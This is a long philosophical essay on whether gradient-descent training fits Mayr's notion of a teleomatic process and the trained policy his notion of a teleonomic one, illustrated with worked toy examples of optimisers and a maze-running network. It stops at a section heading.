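# Is gradient-descent training teleomatic and the trained policy teleonomic?

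## The claim and the words it uses

"Teleomatic" and "teleonomic" are terms from the philosophy of biology for two ways a process can reach an end. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1904–2005) called a process teleomatic if natural law alone takes it to its end state, as gravity takes a dropped stone to the floor. He called a process teleonomic if a program, in the sense of stored information, guides it to its end, as an inherited program guides a migrating bird. Mayr had living things in mind, but the terms can also be applied to AI. Most current AI systems are trained by gradient descent, a long automatic procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs well. The two-level reading treats this procedure as teleomatic and the behaviour of the finished network as teleonomic.

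Suppose a network has to walk a small figure through computer mazes, each containing a piece of food. Before training, the figure blunders about. Training then changes the network's numbers in many thousands of small corrections, each of which depends only on which way is downhill, at that moment, on a measure of how badly the network is doing. This process brings to mind a stone rolling into a valley. After training, the figure goes to the food, and when a corridor is closed off, it takes another one if the training went well. Anybody watching would describe the figure much as they would describe a mouse.

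### What happens to the network

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, that fix how it responds to every input. In the maze, the input is the layout of the walls and the positions of the food and the figure, all written as numbers. The network multiplies these by its weights, adds up the products, puts the sums through a simple fixed function, and does the same again with the results, layer after layer, until four numbers come out: the probabilities of a step up, down, left and right. Considered only by its inputs and outputs, the trained network is a policy, a rule that assigns an action (or probabilities over actions) to each situation.

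Training needs a score. The designer of the maze defines a reward, a number that the surrounding software gives after each move, such as 1 when the figure reaches the food and 0 otherwise. From the rewards, the software computes a loss, which is the number that training reduces. For the maze, the loss can simply be the average reward per attempt with a minus sign in front, so that more food means a lower loss. Other networks learn without rewards from worked examples, such as photographs with correct captions, and their loss measures the gap between the network's answers and the correct ones.

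The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight. Each entry gives the slope of the loss in that weight: how fast the loss would rise if the weight went up a little and all the others stayed put. The update rule is the fixed formula that turns the gradient into a change of weights. In its plainest form it reads:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Suppose a toy network has a single weight w and a loss of (w − 3)², so the slope at any point is 2(w − 3). If training starts at w = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the slope is −6, so the weight moves to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. At 0.6 the slope is −4.8, so the weight moves to 1.08, and the next step takes it to 1.464. The steps shrink as the slope flattens, and the weight approaches 3, where the slope is zero and the update rule would no longer change it.

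With the maze, the software cannot calculate the slope exactly, because the average reward depends on chance and on more attempts than anyone could run, so it estimates the slope from a batch of attempts. One standard method takes each move the figure made, finds the change of weights that would have made that move more probable, multiplies the change by the attempt's reward, and averages the results. Moves that led to food become more probable. The software then runs a fresh batch and repeats the process. The training run is the whole sequence of updates, together with its code, mazes, schedule of step sizes and stopping rule.

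The weights stay fixed after training. The policy can then navigate new mazes without using any reward, loss or gradient, which is one reason it seems natural to describe the training and the trained policy in different words.

### Why biologists wanted new words

Biologists had long been uneasy about saying that a turtle comes ashore in order to lay her eggs. Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, seemed to put the cause after the effect, since she lays the eggs after she comes ashore. It was also associated with Hans Driesch and Henri Bergson, who had used teleological ideas to argue for a directing force in living things beyond physics and chemistry. Careful writers therefore said only that the turtle came ashore and laid her eggs.

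Colin Pittendrigh, who studied biological clocks, thought this scruple rested on a confusion, because one can describe a behaviour as directed to an end without claiming that the end causes it. In 1958 he proposed the word "teleonomic" for end-directed systems, so that biologists could keep the description and drop the suspect metaphysics. He believed he had invented the term, but Hennig (2011), in *Teleonomy*, points out that the psychologist Floyd Allport had used it in 1937 for descriptions of people in terms of what they seem to be trying to do, and that Allport also wanted to keep description separate from explanation.

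Mayr adopted the word "teleonomic" in his 1961 essay *Cause and Effect in Biology* and restricted it to systems that operate on a program of coded information. He borrowed the idea of a program from engineers, and Vitale (2021), in *The Teleological Program*, traces it to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Mayr credited a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow for its account of goal-seeking, but that paper relies on feedback and has no concept of a program.

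Mayr used the idea of a program to answer the puzzle about time. In *The Idea of Teleology*, Mayr (1992) treats a program as something material that exists before the process starts. The goal does not lie in the future, because the program already contains it in coded form. For example, the program that sends the turtle up the beach is in her before she sets out.

Mayr had worked most of this out in a 1974 article, which Hulswit (1996), in *Teleology*, credits with a tremendous influence on later debate, well beyond biology. The article compares saying that the wood thrush migrates "in order to" escape the winter with saying that it migrates and "thereby" escapes the winter. Mayr held that the second sentence is no more causal than the first and leaves out the fact that a program governs the flight. He therefore accepted "in order to" for processes governed by a program.

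Mayr introduced "teleomatic" in the same article because he thought some philosophers had defined goal-directed processes too broadly, and he wanted a separate term for processes such as a river's flow. Under a definition that includes all processes that "persist toward an end point under varying conditions", for instance, a river would count as goal-directed because it flows into the ocean.

### The definitions and their marks

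A teleomatic process reaches its end state through natural law, with no built-in program to control it. *Teleological and Teleonomic* (MacNeill 2006), a digest of the 1974 article, gives the examples of a red-hot iron bar cooling to the temperature of its surroundings and a rock falling to the ground. Mayr gave much the same examples in an interview for Web of Stories and added that such end points have nothing to do with any cosmic purpose.

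A teleonomic process is, in the 1992 wording, "one that owes its goal-directedness to the operation of a program". MacNeill's examples are the development of a fertilized egg into an adult and the dam that beavers build. Mayr defines a program as "coded or prearranged information" that controls a process and leads it toward a goal. The program contains both a blueprint of the goal and instructions for using the blueprint, so a description of the goal alone would not qualify.

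A teleomatic process reaches its end automatically. External forces and conditions cool the hot iron, which contributes only the properties that any iron has. This is why Mayr remarks that "what for?" is the wrong question to ask about such a process. It makes no sense, for example, to ask for what purpose lightning struck a particular tree.

The two kinds of process also differ in how they stop. A teleomatic process ends when its potential runs out, as when the iron has cooled to room temperature and no temperature difference is left to drive the heat flow, or when it meets an obstacle, as when the rock hits the ground. If there were a pit under the rock, it would fall further. A teleonomic process ends at a point its program sets in advance, such as a finished organ, a destination or the final act of a courtship.

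Control by a program defines a teleonomic process, and the other two marks are better taken as symptoms. Mayr firmly rejected some substitutes for this criterion, including self-correction. He characterised goal-seeking by the mechanism that starts it. Development and behaviour constantly use negative feedback, in which a system responds to an error by reducing it, but for Mayr feedback only improves the precision with which a process reaches its goal. Going round a blocked corridor therefore does not yet show that the figure is teleonomic in Mayr's sense, however mouse-like it looks.

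Predictability doesn't make a process programmed either. The philosopher Eve-Marie Engels had objected that a stone's fall is perfectly predictable, so one might as well call the stone programmed to fall, and Ernest Nagel had made the same argument about radioactive decay. Mayr replied that a stone falling in the mountains may kill somebody, and that Engels would have to call it programmed to kill. But nobody predicted the death, and her argument was about what one can predict. His better reply, a few lines earlier, is that any chunk of uranium decays by the same laws as any other, whereas programs are "highly specific and often unique". Natural law produces very general end states, such as lying on the ground or being at room temperature, while a program codes for a particular one.

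Teleomatic processes may still have some direction. The American philosopher Charles Peirce had noticed that heat and diffusion tend toward a final state and do not run backwards. He thought "teleological" was perhaps too strong a word for them and suggested "finious" instead. Mayr accepts the word as a fair name for most of what he calls teleomatic. As Hulswit reads Peirce, however, finious processes are still teleological in a weak sense, because only a general statistical law can explain why they reach their end state, and adding up the separate pushes cannot. Mayr thus draws a sharper line between end points and goals than Peirce would have.

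### Trouble with the line, and with the word

Hennig doubts that the line between teleomatic and teleonomic processes is clear. In the 1974 account, external forces and conditions regulate teleomatic processes, while a program directs teleonomic ones. But a program can be external to the process it directs. The genetic code that regulates a bone's growth is inside the organism, though it is not in any obvious sense inside the process of growth. So bone growth is directed from outside by a program, and counts as both teleomatic and teleonomic.

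One can fix this by dropping the distinction between inside and outside. Mayr grants that everything that happens while a program runs obeys natural law, so the definition of "teleomatic" has to depend on the word "alone". A process is teleomatic if it follows natural law without a program, and teleonomic if it follows natural law with one, so no process is both. But a program then counts wherever it is, so long as it controls the process, and in machine learning a great deal of code surrounds the updates.

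Hennig also objects that Mayr built an explanation into the word. Pittendrigh wanted a term for describing end-directed behaviour before anyone had explained it, but Mayr defined teleonomic behaviour as behaviour that is goal-directed because of a program. Anyone who calls a behaviour teleonomic in Mayr's sense has already accepted that explanation, so they can't use the word for behaviour that is still unexplained.

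George Williams used "teleonomy" differently, as the name of a branch of science, the study of adaptation. Jacques Monod used it for a property of all living things, which serve to preserve and multiply their kind. Some philosophers of biology have concluded that what the term covers is too unsettled for it to be of much use, and that it may be unnecessary. Pittendrigh's generation needed a way to talk about goals without endorsing teleological explanation. Since the 1970s philosophers have shown that explanations by natural selection are themselves teleological, in the harmless sense that a trait exists because of what earlier instances of it did. Once that is accepted, biologists no longer need to avoid teleological language, and "goal-directed" serves as well as "teleonomic".

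This is a good argument against reviving the word in biology. It matters less for the question about networks, which needs only a fixed definition and a set of cases to test it on, and Mayr's definition is fixed enough for that. His definition also requires a program, which one can look for. Mayr had to infer the programs of animals from their behavior, since too little was known about how genes store them. In the maze case the candidate program is a file of numbers that anyone with access can copy, alter and run again, even if nobody can understand it just by looking at it. *Goal attributions in biology*, a philosophical paper, asks whether talk of goals in the life sciences is literally true and, if not, whether it is a bias to remove or a useful shortcut. The same doubt applies to talk of the mouse-like figure's goals. Mayr's criterion offers one way for such talk to be literally true,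 which is that a program exists and directs the behavior.

### Three claims

No known publication states the two-level reading in these words, so there is no canonical version to defend or refute. It breaks into three claims:

1. The training claim: training a network by gradient descent is teleomatic.
2. The policy claim: the behaviour of the trained policy is teleonomic.
3. The matching claim: these two levels correspond to the base objective, which is the criterion by which the learning algorithm selects among possible networks, and the learned objective, which a trained network pursues if it carries out a search of its own. The terms come from research on mesa-optimization, the case in which a trained network is itself an optimizer.

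The claims about training and the policy can be true or false independently. Training might be controlled by a program and produce a policy that also runs on one, or it might, like a landslide, follow no program and produce a policy that has none. The matching claim requires both to be true, and something more.

The claim that training is teleomatic is false if a program controls the updates and leads them to an end that it encodes. The most obvious candidate is the training software, which somebody wrote before the run began and which contains both the loss and the stopping rule. The claim might therefore hold for the bare update rule and fail for the run as a whole. It might fail even for the update rule, which may not be a natural law in any sense Mayr would have accepted. Gravity acts on every stone, whereas an engineer chose the update rule and could have chosen another. And if the engineer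 halts the run while the loss is still falling, the run has neither exhausted a potential nor reached a minimum.

The claim that the trained policy is teleonomic has two parts, and Hennig's complaint is a reason to test them in order. First, the behaviour must be goal-directed, on evidence that does not presuppose a program. A network that has memorised the sequence of turns for each of its training mazes fails this test, because the figure still makes the old turns when the food is moved. Second, the goal-directedness must come from a program. The weights would have to be coded information that controls the steps and in some way contains the goal. They would not qualify if they were only a property of the network's material, as its rate of cooling is a property of iron. Being produced by gradient descent rather than evolution does not in itself rule them out, because Mayr held that the origin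 of a program is irrelevant to its definition, though he wavered over whether a man-made device can be teleonomic in the full sense.

The matching claim is false if the two pairs of terms classify cases differently, which might happen in two ways. First, a policy could run on stored instructions, as an insect's instinct does, without searching through options. It would then be teleonomic but have no learned objective in the strict sense. Second, a teleomatic process has an end point but no goal, so if the training claim is true, training has no objective of its own. We would then still need to explain whose objective the base objective is.

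## How far gradient descent resembles a falling or cooling body

The case for calling training teleomatic is strongest for gradient flow, an idealised version in which the weights change continuously instead of in steps. Each weight moves against the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, at a speed equal to the slope's steepness. Plain gradient descent with very small steps stays close to gradient flow.

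Along such a path the loss can only fall. Take a network with two weights whose slopes at some moment are 3 and −4. The first weight is then falling at a speed of 3 and the second is rising at a speed of 4. To find how fast the loss changes, multiply each slope by the velocity of its weight and add the results: 3 × (−3) + (−4) × 4 = −25. Each weight contributes minus the square of its own slope, so no weight can ever push the loss up. For any number of weights:

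rate of change of the loss = −(slope of weight 1)² − (slope of weight 2)² − …

The right-hand side is minus the squared length of the gradient, which has length 5 in the example. The loss drops quickly where the gradient is large and slowly where it is small, and the weights stop changing where it is zero.

Mayr says that a teleomatic process ends when it has used up its potential, and gradient flow seems to do the same. It also fits his description of the end point of such a process as "an a posteriori phenomenon". A rainstorm ends when the rain stops, and nothing in the storm anticipates that moment. Consider a single weight w with the loss (w² − 1)², which has one valley at −1, another at 1, and a hill between them. A weight that starts at 0.1 slides to 1, and a weight that starts at −0.1 slides to −1. At each moment the weight's movement depends only on the slope at its current position,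 and the end point is where the slope is zero.

The loss acts like a potential, but gradient flow stops wherever the slope is zero, even if the loss could be lower. A weight that starts at exactly 0 stays there, because the top of the hill is level, even though the loss is 1 and could fall to 0. The comparison with falling still holds, since a stone can also lodge in a hollow halfway down a mountain.

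A process can use up a potential without being teleomatic. Hulswit argues that an athlete who runs a race as fast as he can also uses up his potential, though the race is clearly teleonomic. Training and a falling or cooling body both end by using up a potential, but this is evidence that training is teleomatic only if training doesn't resemble the athlete in any other way.

### The cooling bar in numbers

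If Mayr's iron bar starts at 500 degrees in a room at 20 degrees and loses a tenth of the temperature difference each minute, the difference is 480 degrees at first, so the bar cools by 48 degrees in the first minute, to 452. It cools by 43.2 degrees in the second minute, to 408.8, and reaches 369.9 after the third.

In a model with one weight w and the loss ½(w − 20)², the slope of the loss is w − 20. If the weight starts at 500 and the learning rate (the usual name for the step size) is 0.1, the first update gives 500 − 0.1 × 480 = 452, the second gives 408.8 and the third 369.9. The two series are identical because both multiply the distance from 20 by 0.9 at each step. After an hour, or sixty updates, both are at about 20.9.

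If a bar's temperature falls continuously, at a rate of a tenth of the temperature difference per minute, it is at 454.3 degrees after the first minute, and gradient flow gives the same figure. Cooling the bar once a minute and updating the weight in steps are equally coarse versions of this smooth process. The pattern can also hold with many weights. If the squared length of the gradient always stays above some fixed positive multiple of the loss, gradient flow reduces the loss at least exponentially, as cooling reduces the temperature difference. This condition is called the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, and mathematicians can prove that it holds for some networks with far more weights than training examples.

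But the bar and the model agree only in their arithmetic. The bar's 20 is the temperature of a room, whereas somebody wrote the model's 20 into the loss. Such a likeness is also easy to find, because any smooth rule that moves a single number can be described as descent on some function whose slope at each point matches the rule's push. With two or more weights, such a function may not exist, and for some training methods it doesn't.

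### The falling stone and the heavy ball

A falling stone resembles gradient descent less closely than a cooling bar does. Gravity determines the stone's acceleration, whereas in plain gradient descent the gradient determines how fast the weights change. On a slope of constant steepness, a weight changes by the same amount at every update, but a dropped stone falls farther each second. Plain gradient descent is more like a stone sinking through honey, where drag balances the pull almost at once and the speed depends only on the strength of the pull.

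A common variant comes closer to the free fall. Engineers call it momentum, or the heavy-ball method, and its rule carries over part of the previous movement:

new velocity = 0.9 × old velocity − learning rate × slope

new weight = old weight + new velocity

On a constant slope of 1 with a learning rate of 0.1, the speed goes 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on toward 1, much as a stone falling through air approaches its terminal speed. The factor 0.9 does the work of air resistance. Applied to the model with its valley at 20, the two rules give these weights:

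| Update | Plain descent | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 1 | 452 | 452 |
| 2 | 408.8 | 365.6 |
| 3 | 369.9 | 253.3 |
| 4 | 334.9 | 128.9 |
| 5 | 303.4 | 6.0 |

By the fifth update the weight has passed 20, and it continues to about −270 before turning back. The loss rises for much of the way. In this respect the weight behaves like a ball rolling up the far side of a bowl, and unlike a hot iron bar, which doesn't cool below room temperature.

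A rolling ball trades height for speed and speed for height, while friction drains the total energy. Similarly, in the continuous version of the heavy-ball rule, the loss can rise, but the loss plus half the squared speed of the weights cannot, and this total falls whenever the weights are moving. The process ends when the weights are at rest where the gradient is zero. Momentum therefore does little to weaken the claim that training is teleomatic. Some accounts of goal-directedness would count even the ball as seeking the bottom of its bowl, but Mayr's does not, because no program controls the ball.

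### Noise and heat

In most training, as in the maze, the software estimates the slope from a small random batch, so each update to the weights is slightly wrong.

Suppose there are two training examples, one with the loss ½(w − 10)² and the other with ½(w − 30)². The average of the two slopes is w − 20, as before. A batch of one example gives either w − 10 or w − 30, which is the true slope plus or minus 10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight drifts toward 20 but doesn't settle there, because even at 20 the next update moves it by 1 in either direction. It fluctuates around 20 at a typical distance of about 2.3. Halving the learning rate reduces this distance to about 1.6, while averaging four random draws per batch instead halves the original distance. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (2026) describes the classical result that descent with a constant step size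 brings the weights to a neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, and that this neighbourhood grows with the noise.

A speck of dust in water behaves in the same way. Water molecules jostle it, and if it sits in a hollow, it hovers around the lowest point at a distance that depends on the temperature. The learning rate corresponds to the temperature, and engineers call lowering it toward the end of a run "annealing", after the slow cooling of metal. None of this counts against the claim that training is teleomatic, because jostling by molecules follows natural law, and diffusion, which consists of little else, was one of Peirce's examples of a process with a final state.

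The standard formula for how much time a speck jostled by heat spends at each height doesn't carry over to training in general. It relies on heat shaking the speck equally hard in every direction and at every height. Batch noise comes from disagreement between examples, so it varies with the current values of the weights and from one weight to another. If both examples in the toy model had their valley at 20, the noise there would vanish and the weight would come to rest. Networks large enough to fit every training example come close to this.

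*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a further problem with modelling noisy training as gradient flow plus random jolts, as many theorists do. If the batch is the whole data set, the jolts disappear and the model reduces to gradient flow, which poorly describes how plain gradient descent trains neural networks at the learning rates people use.

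### When the loss goes up

In the bar example, the update multiplies the distance from 20 by 0.9. A learning rate of 2.1 would multiply it by −1.1. The weight would go from 500 to −508 and then to 600.8, landing higher on the opposite wall of the valley each time. The swings grow if the valley's curvature, which is how quickly the slope changes as the weight moves, exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate.

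Traditional theory explained the success of gradient descent by assuming that the curvature stays below this threshold. In a 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues found that it typically doesn't. In their example, an image-recognition network trains on part of a standard set of pictures with a learning rate of 0.01, which puts the threshold at 200. The largest curvature climbs, reaching 200 at around step 2,900. The weights then bounce between the valley walls in widening swings, and the loss rises. Then the curvature suddenly drops below 200, and the swings die down. Similar episodes recur for the rest of the run, while the loss falls over the long term. The paper calls this regime the edge of stability.

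The return to stability follows from the update rule itself. When the weights swing across a valley, each update uses the slope of the walls rather than the floor. That slope contains a small extra term, proportional to the square of the swing, that pushes the weights toward places where the valley is less sharply curved. Wider swings push harder, and the weights return to where plain descent is stable. Cohen and colleagues call this an automatic negative feedback mechanism. Mayr did not treat feedback as the mark of a goal, so on his account this mechanism does not make training goal-directed. That helps the claim that training is teleomatic, since nobody wrote an instruction to keep the curvature near 200.

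Cohen and colleagues average out the swings and derive an equation, the central flow, for the smooth path that remains. The loss never rises along this path, though it falls more slowly than under gradient flow. The ordinary loss curve is the loss along this path plus a contribution from the swings. The derivation is informal, but its predictions closely match real runs on several kinds of network. They become less accurate at very large learning rates, and errors seem more common with cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models. The analysis also covers only training on the whole data set at once, and no one has produced an equivalent for random batches.

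The central flow also has something like Mayr's other way of ending, in which an external obstacle stops the process. The threshold acts as a wall that the path touches and slides along, and the central flow paper notes that the same mathematics describes bodies in contact. In principle the path can come to rest on a slope if the downhill direction points straight into the wall, as a stone rests on the ground while gravity still pulls at it. But Hulswit complains that what counts as external depends on how one draws the boundary of the system, and his complaint applies here. Nothing outside the weights blocks them, since the landscape and the learning rate together determine where the wall is.

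The learning rate therefore affects which network training produces as well as how fast it trains. The rate of cooling can likewise affect the result, since steel quenched in water comes out harder than steel left to cool slowly.

### Adam

Engineers train many large networks with a more elaborate rule called Adam. Adam keeps a running average of recent slopes, much like momentum, and a second running average of their squares. For each weight, it divides the first average by the square root of the second, which largely cancels the size of the slope. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight that starts at 500 goes to 499.9, then to about 499.8, and it would start at the same pace if the valley were ten times as steep. A cooling iron bar, by contrast, loses heat faster when it is red-hot than when it is lukewarm.

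Adam's division by slope size matters more once batches are random. If nine of ten examples have a slope of −1 and the other has a slope of 11, the average slope is 0.2, so plain descent lowers the weight on average. If Adam's memory were only one step long, it would divide every slope by its own size. Every move would then have the same length, and the weight would go up nine times for each time it went down, so the loss would rise. Adam's usual memory is far longer and the distortion far smaller, but *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* reviews a related example, published by Reddi and colleagues in 2018, in which Adam settles at a suboptimal point.

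Published results on where Adam converges appear to conflict. According to *Convergence and Dynamical Behavior of the ADAM Algorithm for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (2018), a continuous-time version of Adam converges to points where the gradient is zero, and the actual algorithm stays close to this path when its steps are small. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) concludes that Adam typically does not converge to such points, but to zeros of what the paper calls the Adam vector field, which describes the large-scale movement of the weights under Adam and differs from the downhill direction of the loss. According to *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (2026), Adam converges to a zero of the gradient when there is no noise, and to a zero of the Adam vector field on certain noisy problems.

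The earlier result probably still holds because the divisor is nearly constant from one batch to the next when Adam's memory is long compared with the pace of training. The average move is then zero only where the average slope is zero. With a shorter memory, the divisor varies much more from batch to batch, and the moves can average to zero where the slopes don't.

A training run with Adam can automatically reach an end state where the loss still has some slope. Mayr's phrase about potential then applies only if "potential" means whatever drives Adam, and Adam's update field is not guaranteed to be the gradient of any function. This weakens the analogy with the cooling bar, though usually only slightly in practice.

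### Updates with no landscape

Some training methods do not move the weights downhill on any single function. One can test for this by comparing how two weights affect the push on each other. If both weights are moving downhill on the same function, the two effects must be equal, because both are given by the same second derivative of that function.

Temporal-difference learning fails the test. Programmers use it to teach a network how much reward to expect from each situation, by correcting each estimate toward the estimate for the next situation. Suppose that in the maze, square A leads to square B, and B leads to the food, which is worth 1. Let a and b be the estimates for the two squares, and let rewards lose a tenth of their value with each step of delay. The updates are:

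change in a = learning rate × (0.9 × b − a)

change in b = learning rate × (1 − b)

The update to a depends on b, but the update to b does not depend on a, so the two updates cannot both follow the gradient of a single function. It is as if heat could pass from one iron bar to another but never back. These particular estimates still settle, at 1 for b and 0.9 for a, so a process can have an end state without following the gradient of any function.

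It can also fail to settle. Suppose that a network with a single weight w gives one square the estimate w and the next square the estimate 2w, and that the software updates only after a move from the first square to the second. There is no food anywhere, so the correct weight is 0. Each update changes w by the learning rate times (0.9 × 2w − w), which with a learning rate of 0.1 is an increase of 8 per cent. After thirty updates w has grown tenfold, and it never stops growing. One could still draw a landscape for this, since there is only one weight, but it would be a hill that slopes down forever, and its height would not measure the error of the estimates.

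Two-player training differs from a falling or cooling body in another way. In a generative adversarial network, one network learns to produce images that pass as real photographs, while a second learns to tell them apart from real ones. The simplest model of this contest has two weights, x and y, and the score x × y. One side changes x to lower the score, and the other changes y to raise it. In continuous time, the pair (x, y) keeps circling the point (0, 0). In steps of 0.1, it spirals slowly outward. Each side moves down its own slope, but the pair as a whole does not descend any one surface, because something that always moves downhill cannot return to its starting point.

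Mayr's term "teleomatic" covers processes that reach an end state through natural law. A pair of networks that keeps circling during training has no end state, like a planet in orbit, so it would not be teleomatic even if no program controlled it. The claim that "neural networks train teleomatically" is therefore too broad. It could be true only of methods that settle, and the analogy with a cooling bar holds only for those that descend a single function.

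### Where reward enters

The figure in the maze learned by a rule that makes rewarded moves more probable, and despite the rewards this rule does have a landscape. Engineers call it the policy-gradient rule, and for a single move it reads:

change in weights = learning rate × reward × slope of the log-probability of that move

The last factor points in the direction that makes the move more likely, and the logarithm in it compensates for frequent moves appearing more often in the batch.

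In an example with one junction and one weight w, the figure turns right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The slope of the log-probability is 1 − p for a right turn and −p for a left turn. Food on the right gives a reward of 1, and there is nothing on the left. Each turn changes w by the learning rate times the reward times the slope. If the learning rate is 1 and w starts at 0, p starts at one half. A right turn then raises w by 1 × 1 × 0.5 to 0.5 and p to 0.62. A second right turn raises w to 0.88 and p to 0.71. A left turn earns no reward, so w doesn't change.

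The figure turns right with probability p, so the average change is p × (1 − p), which equals the slope of the average reward as w varies. A policy-gradient update is therefore a noisy step up the average reward, or down its negative, and on average it behaves like any other gradient-descent step.

A single update may differ greatly from the average. Adding 10 to both rewards makes right worth 11 and left worth 10. Right is still better by the same margin, and the average change in w is still p × (1 − p). But if the figure happens to turn left first, w drops to −5 and the probability of turning right falls below 1 per cent, so the large reward has made the worse move much more likely. In practice, programmers subtract a typical reward before multiplying, which removes most of this noise.

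As the example shows, the reward enters as a multiplier. It sets the length of a step, and its sign can reverse the step, while the move the figure has just made determines the line along which the weights shift. The rule does not feed the reward to the network as an input, and the alignment researcher Alex Turner has based an argument about the goals of trained networks on this point. For the comparison with falling bodies, it matters that the software records the reward before it makes the update, so no future reward draws the weights toward it.

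### Mayr's marks on a single update

A single update is about as passive and automatic as a fall, because the weights, the batch and the learning rate determine its result. The update rule is also general, a property Mayr contrasts with the specificity of programs. The same formula trains a maze-runner and a translator, and they turn out differently because their loss landscapes differ, just as two substances cool at different rates under one law.

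The update also contains no goal. In the toy model with its valley at 3, the first update used a slope of −6 and a step size of 0.1. A loss with a constant slope of −6 and no valley would have produced the same update, so we cannot answer the question "what for?" from the update alone.

A single gradient-descent update does not meet the criterion of having an endpoint, because it is only one step. Only a sequence of updates can reach a point where the gradient is zero, and whether it does depends on the optimization method and the loss landscape.

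The gradient-descent update meets the natural-law criterion by analogy at best, because engineers choose the formula. If they change its minus sign to a plus, the same chip moves the weights in the direction that increases the loss.

Mayr's defining condition, the absence of a controlling program, is the hardest to establish by looking at updates. In *Universality of Gradient Descent Neural Network Training*, Welper (2020) proves that gradient descent can carry out a program. He takes a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and assigns each of its states to a corner of a many-dimensional triangle. He then shapes the loss with slides and barriers so that successive updates visit the corners in the order the machine would compute, and training finishes one step after the machine would.

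The construction is artificial, and Welper doesn't intend it for practical use. Some of the weights follow a variant rule that jumps straight to a corner determined by the slope. Ensuring that the loss never rises requires added layers large enough to encode every state the machine could be in, and in a more compact version the loss sometimes rises. In the larger version, each update is a local downhill move, and the whole sequence executes a program. A marble run that adds numbers works in the same way, since each marble only rolls downhill and the shape of the track determines the calculation.

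## The training script as a program

Like a marble run that adds numbers, a network's training has to be set up in advance, and much of that setup goes into a text file, the training script. For the maze, the script might first generate ten thousand mazes and fill the network with random weights. It would then repeatedly let the figure attempt a batch of 64 mazes, compute the loss from the rewards, estimate the slopes, and change each weight by the update rule. After 50,000 updates, it would cut the learning rate to a tenth, and after 100,000 it would save the weights and stop. Once the engineer starts the script, it can run unattended.

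The main objection to the claim that training is teleomatic is that the training script is a program in Mayr's sense, meaning coded or prearranged information that controls a process and leads it toward a given end. Mayr, who coined "teleomatic", also held that man-made machines can run on programs. If this is right, a training run is teleonomic by his definition.

### Does the script fit the definition?

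The script fits most of the definition. It is coded, because it is a string of characters that a computer translates into operations. It is prearranged, because it exists before the first update. It controls the run, because if the engineer changes 50,000 to 5,000 in the file, the learning rate falls earlier on the same chip with the same mazes. It also contains instructions, as Mayr requires, in a more literal sense than DNA does.

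The phrase "toward a given end" is harder to apply. One end in the script is the 100,000th update, but this is a poor goal because the run would stop there even if the figure were still moving clumsily. However, Mayr's 1974 article cites a clock as a programmed machine because its maker arranged for it to strike on the hour, and a script that stops after a set number of updates is much the same.

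The other end is a low loss. One could object that the script doesn't contain this end, because it doesn't list the final weights, and two runs that start from different random weights finish with different networks. Mayr used the word "blueprint", but a loss is more like a building inspector's checklist, which can grade any house but doesn't show how to build one.

This objection relies on a stricter standard than Mayr's. He distinguishes closed programs, whose instructions are complete from the start, from open programs, which can take in information from experience. A newly hatched gosling has a program for following its parent, but it learns who the parent is from early experience. Mayr thought that open programs control most behaviour in higher animals. By his standard, the script can be a program even if the final weights also depend on the mazes and the random start, provided that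 it fixes what counts as doing well. In the toy model with its valley at 3, the script fixes even the final weight, because 3 appears in the formula for the loss.

Mayr accepted for decades that machines can have programs. *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr* (Junger, 1993), a mailing-list post of extracts from one of Mayr's books, includes a passage from his 1961 essay saying that an animal acting on its genetic code is no more and no less purposive than a computer programmed to respond suitably to its inputs. In 1974 he said that he had deliberately chosen a definition that draws no line between organisms and machines. MacNeill lists among the 1974 article's conclusions that teleonomic behaviour occurs only in organisms and man-made machines. Mayr drew back from this position in 1992, but how far depends on what he thought was wrong with one odd example.

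### Loaded dice

In a passage of the 1974 article that Vitale quotes, Mayr suggests that the simplest program is perhaps the weight in a loaded die. If a bit of lead is hidden under the face with one dot, the die's centre of gravity is lowest when that face is down. It then takes a harder knock to tip the die off that face, so the six comes up more than one time in six. Natural law governs every bounce, and the lead only changes the odds of which face lands up.

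An engineered loss is much like a loaded die. An engineer who writes (w − 5)² instead of (w − 3)² changes where the weight w settles, but the update rule stays the same, just as gravity is the same for honest and loaded dice. Random batches even add some randomness, as tumbling does for a die. However, an honest die still falls and lands on some face, whereas without a loss the weights would not move at all. The loss both moves the weights, as gravity moves a die, and influences where they settle, as the lead in a loaded die influences how it lands.

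On the 1974 account, then, the loss is a program even without the rest of the script. But that account leaves hardly anything for "teleomatic" to apply to. A pebble with a dense lump of mineral at one end tends to come to rest with the lump down, for the same reason as the die. Nobody put the lump there, but Mayr holds that the origin of a program is irrelevant, and he would have accepted one that arose by a single lucky mutation. So if the lead in the die is a program, the lump is one too, and so is the valley that takes a river to the sea. One could reply that "prearranged" implies somebody who did the arranging, but then the origin matters after all.

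In 1992 Mayr noted that others had criticised this use of the term, and wrote that "human artifacts are only analogs" and that truly teleonomic activities depend on possessing a program. He may have meant only that a piece of lead is not a program. That would be a sensible correction, but it would not support the claim that training is teleomatic, because a training script, unlike a piece of lead, contains instructions. This reading fits a remark two pages later, where Mayr describes a "strict equivalence" between the programs of information theorists and those of biologists.

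If he meant that no artifact is truly teleonomic, then a training run is not teleonomic, but neither is a trained policy, which is also an artifact. This would answer the objection to the first half of the two-level reading but make the second half false. Mayr's narrower account of the term in *Changing ideologies*, an interview recorded in 1997, has the same result. There a teleonomic process gets its goal from an organism's genetic programme, and neither a training run nor a maze-running network has one. Vitale finds the exclusion of artifacts paradoxical in any case, because Mayr took his idea of a program from the computer.

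A defender might say that only the script is an artifact in the relevant sense, because people write scripts but nobody writes a network's weights. But this also makes a program's origin matter. If being man-made disqualifies the script, it is hard to see how the policy could still qualify.

### The stone and the nut

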